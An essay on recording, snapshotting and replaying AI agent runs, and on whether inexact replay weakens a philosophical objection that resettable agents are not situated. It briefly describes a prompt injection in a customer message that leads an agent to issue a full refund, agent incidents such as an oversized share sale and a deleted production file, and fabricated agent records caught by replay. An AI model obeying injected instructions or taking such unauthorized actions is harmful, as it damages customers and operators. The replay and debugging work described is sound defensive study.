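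A process checkpoint includes memory. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that pauses a program and everything it has started, then writes their memory, processor registers and lists of open files to disk. It can later recreate the programs, which continue from the instruction where they stopped. For an open file, CRIU usually stores only the name and the program's position in it, so the developer has to save the contents separately.

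A virtual-machine snapshot covers a whole simulated computer, including its kernel. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for running small virtual machines, saves a machine's memory and the state of its processors and devices, but not its virtual disk, which the operator has to copy at the same moment. If the disk and the memory come from different times, the restored kernel works with outdated information about the disk and may damage files.

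Some agent frameworks, such as LangGraph, save their own checkpoints. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes LangGraph's "time travel" feature, which resumes from a saved state and then calls the live model again. The new replies may differ from the old ones.

| Method | What it saves | What the developer must save separately |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Files inside the container | Shared folders, running programs |
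| CRIU checkpoint | Memory, registers and open-file lists of chosen programs | Contents of the files |
| Firecracker snapshot | Memory, processors and devices of a virtual machine | The virtual disk |
| Agent-framework checkpoint | The agent's conversation and variables | Files and other programs |

### Connections, clocks and random numbers

A snapshot saves only one end of a network connection, so a restored program may try to use a connection that the server closed hours ago. CRIU can save an open connection, but the restored program can use it only if the other end still has it open and has received nothing new since the snapshot. Firecracker doesn't guarantee that connections survive. If the developer takes the snapshot while an agent is waiting for a model's reply, the restored agent will probably get an error instead, and may retry or give up. Taking snapshots between rounds, when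 no request is in progress, is safer.

A program restored by CRIU reads the host's current date, while a virtual machine restored by Firecracker continues from the time of the snapshot until something sets its clock. When the clock jumps forward, a program may treat a timeout as expired.

A snapshot of memory includes the state of any pseudo-random number generator. This helps with replay, because a test runner that shuffles its tests may choose the same order again. But if a company starts two agents from one snapshot to serve two customers, both may generate the same "unique" identifier for a payment, and the payment service may then ignore the second payment as a duplicate. Recent Linux kernels can refresh their own generator when the virtual-machine software signals a restore, but a program with a private generator may keep using the old state, so a restored machine can repeat some random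 draws and not others.

None of these methods saves the state of a remote service, such as a hosted model. They also restore only the starting point. The programs then run live, so a rerun can still differ from the original run. For example, two programs may finish in a different order.

### Recording inputs instead of state

The debugger rr, which Robert O'Callahan and colleagues described in 2017, can repeat what a program does after the starting point. It relies on the fact that a processor given the same instructions and data computes the same results. Let $x_t$ be the contents of a program's memory and registers at step $t$, and let $n_t$ be whatever arrives from outside at that step, which is usually nothing. Then

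$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, n_t),$$

where $f$ is deterministic. If the debugger has the initial state $x_0$ and a log of every $n_t$, it can recompute all the later states. The argument is the same induction that applies to two copies of a model.

The log has to contain everything the program can't compute itself, including the contents of files it reads, data from the network, the time of day, and when signals interrupt it. The order in which threads run also matters, so rr runs one thread at a time and records exactly where it switches. On replay, rr executes the program's instructions again but supplies the recorded bytes when the program reads a file. A developer can therefore replay a crash many times, even after someone has deleted the file that caused it.

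An agent's program calls a hosted model over the network, so the model's reply is also an outside input. *Causal Agent Replay* applies rr's principle at this level by logging the whole reply and re-executing the ordinary code around it. In the earlier notation for one round, such a tool logs the model's output $Y_r$ and the observation $O_r$. During replay, it reruns only the code that builds the context, parses the output and updates the program's state.

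The replay needs no GPU and no access to the model, so rounding, batching and sampling can't affect it. It also works after the provider has retired the model.

When a developer uses rr on an ordinary program, the replay re-executes the faulty code. An agent's bad decision usually comes from the model, however, and a tool that replays the model's logged replies doesn't run the model again. The replay can reveal a bug in the parser, but not whether the model would produce the same action a second time.

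In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) presents ActiveGraph, a system that derives an agent's whole state from a log of events. Its replays are deterministic, but he writes that this is "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible". In his demonstration, an agent that researches companies made 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, all answered from stored responses, and two runs produced identical logs.

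The code around the model also has to be deterministic. ActiveGraph therefore forbids that code from reading the clock or drawing random numbers directly. Code that breaks the rule works normally the first time, but strict replay stops at the first event that differs from the log.

### What the recording needs to include

A log made for comparing runs may be useless for playback. Khatchadourian found that the program behind his experiments had rewritten the logs of cases whose decisions varied, leaving the lists of tool outputs empty. The logs still showed which tools the agent had called, but a replay would have had no outputs to return. Under his protocol, DFAH, a log should record each attempt's arguments, results, errors and retries, in order. He also warns that a hash (a short code computed from some data) can show that a value changed but not what it was.

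What a recorder misses depends on where it sits. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a tool that records network traffic through a proxy between the agent and the services it calls. It then replays the saved exchanges with outside network access blocked. According to the project's own description (Taiwrash, *agrepl*), this works for programs in any language without changes to their code. However, a proxy doesn't capture a program's reads of the clock or local files. If the program puts the current time in its prompt, its next request may no longer match the recorded one.

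In *Chronicle*, a system by Chawla and Koul (2026), developers instead mark every point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Chronicle saves the input and output at each point. Developers can mark local operations as well as network calls, but an unmarked call runs live during replay, and Chronicle does not check it.

The tool also needs a rule for choosing which recorded result to return. Suppose the agent working on the leap-year bug runs the tests, edits the function and runs the tests again. The two commands are identical, but the tests fail the first time and pass the second. A lookup based only on the content of the request could return the failure both times. Chronicle looks up results by the name of the call and how many times the agent has made it, so the second test command gets the second result.

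A lookup by name and number has the opposite problem, because a different question asked at the same point could receive the old answer. Chronicle stops if a played-back call occurs more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't detect calls that change order while their counts stay the same. SymTrace, presented in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), requires both the position and the content of each request to match. That is a better safeguard, but even a harmless change to a prompt ends the playback.

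### How much of the run to play back

Playing back every recorded model and tool output tests only the code between the model and the tools. Chawla and Koul give the example of a trading agent that received a request for about $1,000 of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the trading tool and wants to know whether it would have stopped the sale. In a full playback the trading tool never runs, so the recorded sale appears whether or not the limit works.

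Chronicle's solution, cut-point replay, lets the developer choose which calls to run live. Here it plays back the model's original trade order, runs the new trading tool on that order, then runs the next model call live. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the new one.

Chawla and Koul tested this on six incidents, including an excessive refund and a deleted production file. In all six, the cut-point test rejected the faulty tool and accepted the corrected one. They then made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, such as changing a comparison or a constant. Cut-point tests detected 51 of them, while full playback detected none. Of the other 141, 110 made no detectable difference with the recorded input, and 31 changed details that the tests were designed not to check. None of these 141 allowed the original unsafe action.

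The six recordings also replayed identically 20 times, but all of them used deterministic code in place of the model. As Chawla and Koul say, the result shows that Chronicle's record and lookup work, but it is not evidence that a real model would have repeated itself. The incidents are also simple, with three steps each and no loops or retries, and the same people wrote the faults, the fixes and the tests.

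SymTrace plays back the start of a run, up to a point the developer chooses, and runs everything after it live. If a developer tries to repair an agent by changing an instruction and a rerun of the whole task succeeds, the change may have worked, or the model may have sampled a better route before the change had any effect. Playing back the recorded steps before the change prevents the model from taking a different route during them.

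Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs of web tasks by multi-agent systems. They used DeepSeek's V4 Flash model at temperature 0. When they reran whole tasks, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. SymTrace, which holds part of the run fixed, raised this to 81%, though the live part could still go differently. SymTrace reproduced the failure in all three attempts in 52% of cases, compared with 41% for full reruns.

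Their repairs also succeeded more often from a recorded start. Methods that restarted the task repaired at most 6.9% of the failures within three attempts, while playing back the earlier steps and intervening once at a suspicious step repaired 20.1%. The two approaches gave the agents different information about what had gone wrong, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of playback alone.

A system can also replay an agent's actions without the model. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for routine jobs such as logging the weather every half hour. A model performs the job once, and the system turns its tool calls into a fixed list of steps, which it later runs on live tools with the current date and data. In 100 repetitions of one job, the system called the tools in the same order every time, as expected from a fixed list. It would also repeat any poor choice the model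 made in the first run.

### What "exact" means in NovaFabric

NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder for agents, offers several kinds of replay, each with its own stated guarantee. The names for these kinds changed meaning between the September 2026 paper and an October technical report, *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026).

| Mode | September paper | October report |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the record and runs nothing | The same |
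| Mocked | Reruns the agent's program with recorded model replies and live tools | Also plays back the results of supported tools |
| Semantic | Calls a live model, possibly a different one, and compares the meaning of its replies with the originals | Scores the recorded replies by similarity of text and runs nothing |
| Exact | Reruns the same model in the same environment | Checks whether the run qualifies and runs nothing |
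| Intervention | Not included | Reruns the program with a changed model reply (experimental) |

In the October version, only the mocked and intervention modes rerun the agent's program. The "exact" mode reports whether the recording specifies a fixed environment and a seed for every call. A run can meet both conditions and still not repeat, as the earlier experiments with seeds showed.

In the September paper, Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested mocked replay on ten scenarios in which agents decide whether to release software. No replay called a live model, but only two of the ten ran to completion, because the system played back the model's replies and not the tools' results. The October version can return recorded results from many tools, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili hasn't yet repeated the evaluation with it.

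An operator can also have NovaFabric digitally sign a recording so that auditors can detect later changes to it. The signature doesn't protect against the holder of the signing key, who can sign a false record.

### A question the recording can't answer

A developer may want to play back recorded tool results while running the model live, to see whether it makes the same decisions from the same information. But the agent may make a tool call that isn't in the recording.

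In the recorded run of the leap-year example, the agent opens the file that contains the date function, changes a comparison and runs the tests. In the rerun, it opens the same file but then asks to read the existing tests, which the recording doesn't contain.

The replay tool can stop the run and report where the agent diverged from the recording. By default, NovaFabric's mocked replay does this for any unmatched call, or if the program finishes without using all the recorded answers. ActiveGraph's strict mode and SymTrace also stop at a mismatch. The developer learns that the agent took a different step, but not whether it would have fixed the bug.

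Stopping also makes the completed runs unrepresentative. Suppose an agent makes 31 tool calls, and each has a 5% chance of having no recorded response. Only about 20% of the reruns would reach the end ($0.95^{31} \approx 0.20$). Those runs would all have stayed close to the original, so a developer who counted only completed runs would greatly overestimate the agent's consistency.

The tool can simulate an answer, using either rules or another language model. For example, a model could write a plausible test file for the date function, and the agent could continue. But the invented file might include a test that the real file lacks, such as one checking that 2100 isn't a leap year. The agent might then fix a second problem that it wouldn't have noticed in the real project. Simulation is more useful for seeing how an agent handles a type of situation than for learning what it would have done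 in this one.

A related option is to return the recorded answer to the most similar request. The roadmap in agrepl's description includes such matching. If the agent searches for "leap" instead of "leap year", the old search results may be close enough. But if it asks for the test file and receives the source file, the answer is wrong, and the agent's context contains no sign of the error.

**Call live.** The tool can also send the new request to the real environment, as ActiveGraph's permissive mode does when a request has no recorded match. This works well for the leap-year bug if the developer has restored the original project, because the test file is there to read.

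Mixing recorded replies with live commands can cause errors a few steps later. Suppose the agent changes a function with the same command as in the recording. The replay tool returns the recorded reply, "file saved", without changing any file. The agent then runs a single test, which it didn't do in the recording, so the tool sends the command to the live project. The test fails because the live file still contains the old code. The agent now has a message that its change was saved and a test result that contradicts it, a combination no real run could have produced.

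The developer can avoid this by restoring a snapshot and rerunning every file operation and test, including those with recorded answers. Playback is then needed only for services outside the snapshot. If a request to one of these services matches no recording, a live call returns today's data and may have lasting effects. NovaFabric therefore sorts tools by the changes they can make, and runs those that can write or act externally only if the operator has allowed it. A live call may be acceptable for an unmatched price lookup if the developer notes that the price is new, but it is sensible to stop the replay if the unmatched request would send a payment.

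### The sameness each method delivers

The table uses the five grades of sameness set out at the start to compare what each of these methods delivers when it works as intended.

| Method | What repeats | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot with an ordinary live model | The distribution over outcomes | The model's version and settings, and every relevant outside service, are unchanged |
| Snapshot with bitwise reproducible inference | The tokens | Tool results don't depend on timing, the clock or outside services |
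| rr recording of the agent's program | The bits within that program | The log covers all its inputs |
| Full playback of model and tool outputs | The tokens | The record is complete and the agent's code is unchanged |
| Playback of the start, then live calls | The tokens up to the switch | The environment matches the recorded start |
| Recorded tool results with a live model | The distribution over outcomes | Every request has a recorded answer |
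| Fixed list of tool calls without a model | The order of the tools | Every step still works on the live tools |

Full playback is the most exact repetition available to customers of a hosted model. It doesn't reproduce the model's computation bit for bit, because it never computes the model's scores. The condition for using recorded tool results with a live model will rarely hold for long tasks, so that combination suits short tasks with few possible tool calls.

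Playing back a full recording gives good evidence of what an agent did. *reproducible agent trajectory*, a note on verifying the work of coding agents, proposes rerunning an agent's recorded actions to check that they produce the code it submitted. If they don't, the record is incomplete or fabricated. The check doesn't run the model, so the model's variability doesn't affect the result.

Playing back a recording can't show what the agent would do if it ran again. Suppose an agent escalates a suspicious transaction 90% of the time and dismisses it 10% of the time, and the developer happens to record a dismissal. Playing the recording back 250 times gives 250 dismissals. Mudasiru reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 over 250 replays, but a working recorder should achieve that score with any agent, however erratic, because the score measures the recorder and not the agent's consistency.

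To estimate the agent's behaviour, the developer has to restore the recorded context and call the model live, many times. If 5 of 50 such calls led to a dismissal, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. *Causal Agent Replay* is built for this kind of test, but the paper omits match rates and the number of trials behind its report that a local model replayed exactly.

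The same method can find the step at which a run became hard to change. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay*, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The tool goes back to each step in turn and has the model choose again repeatedly. A new choice at an early step can prevent the refund, but partly because all the later steps are rerun too. The tool therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference. Here that step is the decision to refund, because the later steps only carry it out.

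Even these live trials show how the agent behaves only in the situation that the developer restored. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proposes a way to verify agents' actions, describes replay fidelity as internal consistency under the recorded context. It does not claim that the world during the replay resembles the world during the original run. The trials also require the model to be available. A complete recording of an agent that used the retired Claude Sonnet 4 will still play back exactly, but developers who relied on Anthropic's API can no longer test whether the agent would make the same choices.

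## Whether inexact replay weakens the resettability objection

According to the resettability objection, an agent in a digital environment isn't situated in its world as a living body is, because whoever runs the environment can undo an episode and then make the same episode happen again. Differences between reruns bear on the second ability, and making "the same episode happen again" could mean at least four things.

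### Four versions of the premise

- Actual repetition: when someone restarts an agent from a stored state, it normally produces the same run, token for token.
- Possible repetition: an operator with enough control could make it do so.
- Same odds: reruns from the stored state may differ, but each outcome has the same probability every time.
- Restoration: the operator can return the agent and its environment to the stored state, whatever happens next.

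One version can be true when another is false. A server may be able to repeat a run exactly, but its owner may leave deterministic mode off. An operator may restore every file perfectly but connect the agent to a newer model, which changes the probabilities of its outputs.

The table shows what the two sources of variation do to each version.

| Version | Effect of inference nondeterminism | Effect of environment drift |
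|---|---|---|
| Actual repetition | Defeats it for most hosted agents | Defeats it for most agents that use live services |
| Possible repetition | Doesn't defeat it, because deterministic inference exists | Defeats it where the operator doesn't control the environment |
| Same odds | Mostly leaves it intact | Often defeats it over weeks or months |
| Restoration | Leaves it intact | Limits it to what the operator stored |

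The claim is weakest when it is about actual repetition. A thousand answers about Richard Feynman generated with greedy decoding included 80 distinct versions, and pairs of coding runs typically diverged within the first few dozen tokens. The claim is therefore false as a generalisation, though it holds in some cases, such as on a private server that handles one request at a time.

Repetition is still possible despite these results. Hydari and Iqbal compare an agent's sampling to a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random draws to estimate a quantity. People describe such a simulation in terms of probabilities, but they can reproduce a particular run by fixing the seed and controlling the program and its numerical environment. DETENT's seeded answers matched bit for bit, which shows that this also works for a language model on a busy server.

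The difficulty is deciding what "enough control" includes. Joshi and colleagues point out that a server can be deterministic if its input is taken to be the whole batch, even though each user gets varying answers to the same prompt. So whether the same input gives the same output depends on how much of the surroundings counts as input. For an agent that browses the web and writes to customers, the input would include other companies' databases and other people's moods, and nobody controls all of these.

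The odds can stay the same even when the batches don't. Let $s$ be the stored state, $e$ the state of the environment outside it, and $\beta(b)$ the proportion of the time that the server is in batch condition $b$. An outcome $y$ then has the probability

$$P(y \mid s, e) = \sum_b \beta(b)\, P(y \mid s, e, b).$$

Suppose an agent escalates a case 88% of the time when the server is quiet and 92% of the time when it is busy, and the server is busy half the time. Someone who reruns the agent at random times will see it escalate 90% of the time, both today and next week, even though no one can predict which batch a given run will be processed in. That rate changes only if the pattern of load changes, for example if the developer starts doing all the reruns at night. This effect is probably small, because accuracy hardly changed in Xin and colleagues' test of changing loads, even though much of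 the wording did.

Joshi and colleagues cite tests in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. That swing is much larger, but it doesn't show that the odds changed, because each run is only one draw from them.

Drift changes $e$. If a company rewrites its refund policy, an agent that used to escalate 90% of cases may now escalate 60%. Once a provider retires the model, the agent can't run.

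Rounding has almost no effect on restoration, because restoring a stored file copies every bit exactly instead of recalculating it. The one exception is the KV cache, which may differ slightly if the server rebuilds it from a transcript, but an operator who runs the server can store the cache too. Drift does limit restoration, because a snapshot can't include the rest of the internet.

### The case that exact repetition is an idealization

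Someone who thinks language-model agents can be situated in a world might use these results to argue that the objection wrongly attributes to real agents a perfect repeatability that only an idealized agent has. The objection is about the agents people actually use, which share servers with other users, sample their words and read live data. When an operator restores one of these agents and starts it again, a different episode follows.

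This doesn't yet refute the objection, because idealizations are often harmless. For example, a textbook model that ignores friction is nearly right for a surface with very little friction, and its error shrinks as the friction does. An objector could likewise say that deployed agents repeat their runs closely enough for the objection to hold.

But small numerical differences can produce large differences between runs. The two Django runs first differed by a single word, and only one of them ended in a working patch. Higher precision makes such splits rarer, but those that still occur can be just as large. Deployed agents approximately repeat their success rates, which is enough to predict a benchmark score. The premise, however, is that a particular episode can happen again, and this is false for most deployed agents.

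One could argue further that if nobody can repeat a run, undoing it has an irreversible consequence of its own, because that run will never recur. A recording may preserve every word, but playing it back doesn't make the agent choose again.

Whether this is a loss to the agent depends on what the agent is. If the agent is the program with its weights and stored state, it loses nothing, because all of these survive the reset. If the agent is the particular run, the reset ends it, and no later run brings it back. Most engineers would say they restarted the same agent, which favours the objector. But that is a convention for naming software, and it isn't obvious that it should decide a question about minds.

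### Variation as an engineering choice

An objector can reply that companies could remove the variation by accepting slower kernels. According to Joshi and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab regards nondeterminism in inference as a bug to fix, and it would be surprising if an agent's place in the world depended on such a bug.

But the operator has to make this choice before the run. Suppose a server handled an agent's requests last Tuesday with ordinary kernels, in batches with other customers' requests that nobody recorded. Installing deterministic kernels today would not recover the contents of those batches, so the operator can no longer make that run repeatable. The reply therefore establishes that operators could make future runs repeatable, but a great many past runs still aren't.

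The reply is stronger as an argument that exact replay is irrelevant to whether an agent is situated. LLM-42 lets customers choose determinism for individual requests, so two copies of a coding agent could work on the same leap-year bug on the same server, one with the setting on and one with it off. The setting might not change any token in either run. It would be very odd to conclude that only the agent with the setting off was situated in its world.

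If turning the setting off can't situate an agent, the fact that most servers leave it off does little to help the defender. Turning it on can't remove an agent from its world either, so the objection would be better if it didn't rely on exact repetition.

### Does rounding give an agent a history?

Another reply accepts that runs differ but says the differences don't matter, because they come from noise and not from anything the agent did or underwent. The most developed version of this thought is in Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk about which physical systems could be conscious. He explores the view that a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records. He offers this as a speculation that would solve several puzzles, and says he has no convincing argument for it from first principles.

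A Geiger counter also turns microscopic events into audible clicks, so Aaronson has to explain how it differs from the systems he has in mind. His answer is that a Geiger counter has a "clean digital abstraction layer". By this he means a large-scale description of the system that meets three conditions:

- An outside observer can obtain it without destroying the system.
- Together with knowledge of the environment, it predicts very accurately what the system will do.
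- Any quantum uncertainty appears in it only as random noise with known statistics.

He argues that if a system has such a layer, we can treat the noise as part of the environment the system observes, not as part of the system. He thinks a computer with a quantum random-number generator clearly has one, but that it is an open question whether an animal's brain does.

A language-model agent seems to have one too. Its weights, context, settings and random state are digital, so an operator can read them without harming anything. Rounding is a weaker candidate than the Geiger counter for the kind of amplification he describes. When two tokens nearly tie, a difference in the last digit of a score can lead to a different patch, but the same batch normally gives the same bits. The variation therefore comes mostly from the other requests in the batch, which are part of the environment on any reasonable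 view. Even a decoder that drew its random numbers from radioactive decay would fail his test.

The defender can answer that a difference can become part of the agent's history even if its cause lies outside the agent. The agent can't notice the rounding, but the token selected as a result goes into its context. The agent then reads that token, acts on it and leaves files behind that would otherwise not exist. Much of a person's history also begins with accidents. If a walker trips on a loose stone and breaks a wrist, the injury is part of the walker's life even though the walker didn't put the stone there.

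Rounding can therefore give an agent an unrepeatable history, but the premise about living bodies also requires the agent to have something at stake in what it does. Rounding can change which path the agent takes without giving it anything to lose. Similarly, wiring a coin-tossing machine to a thermostat would make the thermostat's record unrepeatable without giving the thermostat any more at stake.

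The enactive view of mind doesn't make exact repetition important either. Rafiee and Sutton argue that perceiving depends on understanding the effects of one's actions, which requires those effects to be regular. If opening a file had an unrelated effect each time, there would be nothing for the agent to understand. Repeatable effects therefore help such an agent, and resetting the environment leaves them in place.

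The stricter demand, that an agent's own continuation be at stake, does conflict with resets. For the mortal agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe, it matters whether a rescue is available, but not whether the rescued agent would go on to write the same tokens.

### Restoration without repetition

Given these results, the objector can drop the premise about repetition and argue only that an operator can reverse an episode, and that a reversible episode has no lasting consequences for the agent. Rounding noise does not affect this shorter argument.

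It also fits the sources behind the objection better. In Chen and Chen's simulation, resetting the agent's body was enough to stop its words from affecting its survival, whether or not the next episode resembled the last. Aaronson asks what it would mean to kill a system that does nothing irreversible. He notes that someone could in principle restore a classical computation from a backup, or rewind it and erase the memory of any torture. He concludes that moral acts have irreversible consequences only for irreversible systems.

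In his later talk on human specialness, Aaronson applies the same thought to copies. He asks whether someone would have to delete every copy of an AI's code and weights to murder it, if thousands existed on different servers. He finds it hard to see how the answer could depend on whether there is a printout in a closet on the other side of the world. This argument requires only that the AI can be copied and restored, so it applies even if the restored AI doesn't repeat what it did before.

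Variation between reruns even makes this version of the objection more persuasive. Suppose a coding agent solves a problem on 30% of attempts from a given snapshot. If the attempts vary independently, an operator who restores the snapshot after each failure has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, since $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. If every rerun were exact and the operator changed nothing between attempts, an agent that failed once would fail in the same way every time, and the chance would stay at 30%.

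Dreyfus's worry about revocable commitments depends on the same point. Taking back a choice makes it less serious because the person can then choose differently. Someone certain to make the same choice again would gain nothing by taking it back.

Aaronson's complaint that an AI with a refresh button never commits to anything also depends on reruns giving different outputs. He has never wanted to frame an AI's poem or drawing, because he could always get a thousand others that were just as good on average. But with greedy decoding on a deterministic server, he would get the same poem at every click. He could still change the prompt, but each prompt would produce only one poem, which is closer to commitment.

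The shorter argument makes a stronger claim than the original, that the ability to undo an episode is enough to cancel its consequences, even without repetition. There are at least three reasons to doubt this.

If an operator could restore an agent but never does, whatever happened to the agent still stands. And if nobody saved a snapshot, the fact that somebody could have saved one doesn't help the agent.

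Restoration also recovers only the last stored state. The essay *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious AI with roughly human emotions and thought who undergoes an expensive backup once a year. If a fire destroyed her processors eleven months after her last backup, the restored Shriya would have no memory of those months or of anyone she met in them. The months would be lost, because she wouldn't live them again in the same way. The essay argues that backup would transform the significance of death and identity in ways our present concepts can't handle, which is a weaker claim than that nothing would be at stake.

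A coding agent with a snapshot after every step has much less to lose than Shriya. How many consequences restoration removes therefore depends on how often someone saves the state and how quickly they restore it.

Finally, "undo" can mean erasing the obvious records of an event or reversing its physical history. During Aaronson's talk on quantum computers, the audience discussed whether destroying every record of an atrocity would make it never have happened. He was willing to say yes, but only if "every record" included the traces in the air, the soil and the light leaving the Earth. Burning the books and silencing the witnesses would fall far short, and someone would have to run the physical history of the region backwards.

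No server reset does anything like this. The run still used electricity and gave off heat, and the provider may have logged it. A reset only produces a later state that matches an earlier one. That may be all the objector wants, since the restored agent has no trace of what happened. But then the objection relies on the agent having forgotten the episode, and forgetting an event doesn't generally show that it had no lasting consequences.

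### Closing the sandbox

The objector can also dismiss drift as a problem. Web pages and databases belong to the outside world, so an operator can keep the environment from changing by putting everything the agent needs in a sandbox, simulating the clock and disconnecting the network. This makes $e$ constant in the earlier notation.

This is correct if the sandbox includes the server that runs the model. If the files are isolated but the model runs on a shared server, other customers' requests can still change the agent's next token. With a private server, deterministic inference and a closed environment, all four versions of the premise can be true at once.

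But the objection, originally a claim about digital environments in general, then covers much less. Many agents work in environments that nobody can seal, because their job is to answer customers or use other companies' services.

Suppose a support agent emails a customer and promises a refund. Its operator notices the mistake and restores the agent and its records to their state before the email. The next morning the customer replies and quotes the promise. The agent now has to deal with a consequence of a promise that the reset erased from its memory and records.

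This case weakens the objection more than rounding does, because it shows that restoration itself can fail. It also shows why drift isn't quite the right evidence for a defender to use. If a stranger edits a web page overnight, the agent's next run will differ, but the edit isn't a consequence of anything the agent did. Drift prevents repetition, but the defender has to show that the agent's acts have lasting consequences. That requires effects of those acts that no reset can reverse, such as the email.

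Even these effects may not satisfy the premise about living bodies. The customer's reply reaches the agent, but the agent's survival doesn't obviously depend on how it responds. If the company shuts the agent down for responding badly, it can restart the agent from a backup.

### Would a body repeat itself?

Defenders can reply that if repeatability after a reset prevented an agent from being situated, it would prevent people from being situated too. Suppose someone could restore a human body and its surroundings to exactly the state they were in last Monday. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the person would live the same week again. If the laws involve chance, the week might go differently, but the odds of each outcome would be the same. Either way, the body would be no less repeatable than an agent.

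This argument works against the versions of the objection based on possible repetition and same odds, if "enough control" includes powers that nobody has. It doesn't work against the version based on restoration, because operators restore servers every day and nobody has ever restored a body to an earlier state.

Whether that is a difference in kind or only in present technology depends on facts about the brain that nobody yet knows. In his talk on human specialness, Aaronson distinguishes two possibilities. One is that everything that matters about a person is in the neurons and synapses, and the quantum effects underneath are irrelevant noise. A good enough scanner could then copy a person like a file. The other is that a new instance of the same person would have to match the original down to the molecules. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which states that no physical process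 can duplicate an unknown quantum state, would then rule out the copy.

The proof of the theorem takes only a few lines. Physicists measure how alike two quantum states are by their overlap, $c$, which is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if a measurement could always tell them apart. Without a measurement, quantum processes never change the overlap between two states. Now imagine a copying machine that turns any state into two copies of itself. Two states with overlap $c$ would become two pairs, and the overlap between the pairs is $c \times c$. Since the process can't have changed the overlap,

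$$c = c^2,$$

which is true only if $c$ is 0 or 1. The machine would fail for any two states that are partly alike, so no machine can copy them all. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because a measurement generally reveals only part of it and destroys the rest.

Saving a body's state for later would require such a copy. So if the second possibility is right, bodies differ from servers because of physics, and no advance in medicine would change that. Aaronson doesn't claim to know that it is right, and he sees no evidence that the brain processes information non-classically. He suggests only that details too fine to copy might matter to who someone is.

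If the first possibility is right, the objection depends on the current limits of medicine. Suppose a clinic returns a patient's whole body, brain included, to Monday's state every Sunday night. During the week she still gets hungry and has to eat, and if she falls and breaks her arm, it hurts until Sunday. It would be strange to say that she is no longer situated in her world as a living body is. If she is still situated, lasting consequences aren't necessary for being situated, though the premise that undoing an episode removes them may still be true. An objector who disagrees has to accept that weekly resets would stop a person from being situated.

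### Machines that nobody can copy

Artificial agents don't have to be restorable either. According to Aaronson, Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that people should build powerful AIs only on noisy analog hardware until they know how to make such systems safe. It would then be harder for an AI with harmful aims to copy or improve itself. People often call this idea mortal computation, because what such a machine had learned would be lost with its hardware. Aaronson suspects that many will think the idea has no chance, because digital AI is so much more convenient and profitable.

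He also uses this contrast to suggest something different, training AIs to protect and defer to minds that nobody can cleanly copy or back up. His reason is that such minds get only one chance. He isn't sure that such training would make AI safer.

An analog machine of this kind would differ from today's servers in how it stores its state as well as in how consistently it computes. A digital server may round a sum differently from one run to the next, but it can copy its memory perfectly. An analog machine might behave very consistently, yet nobody could save its state and restore it later. Its operator could reset the files it works on, but the machine would keep what it had learned, as a rat does when an experimenter returns it to the start of a maze.
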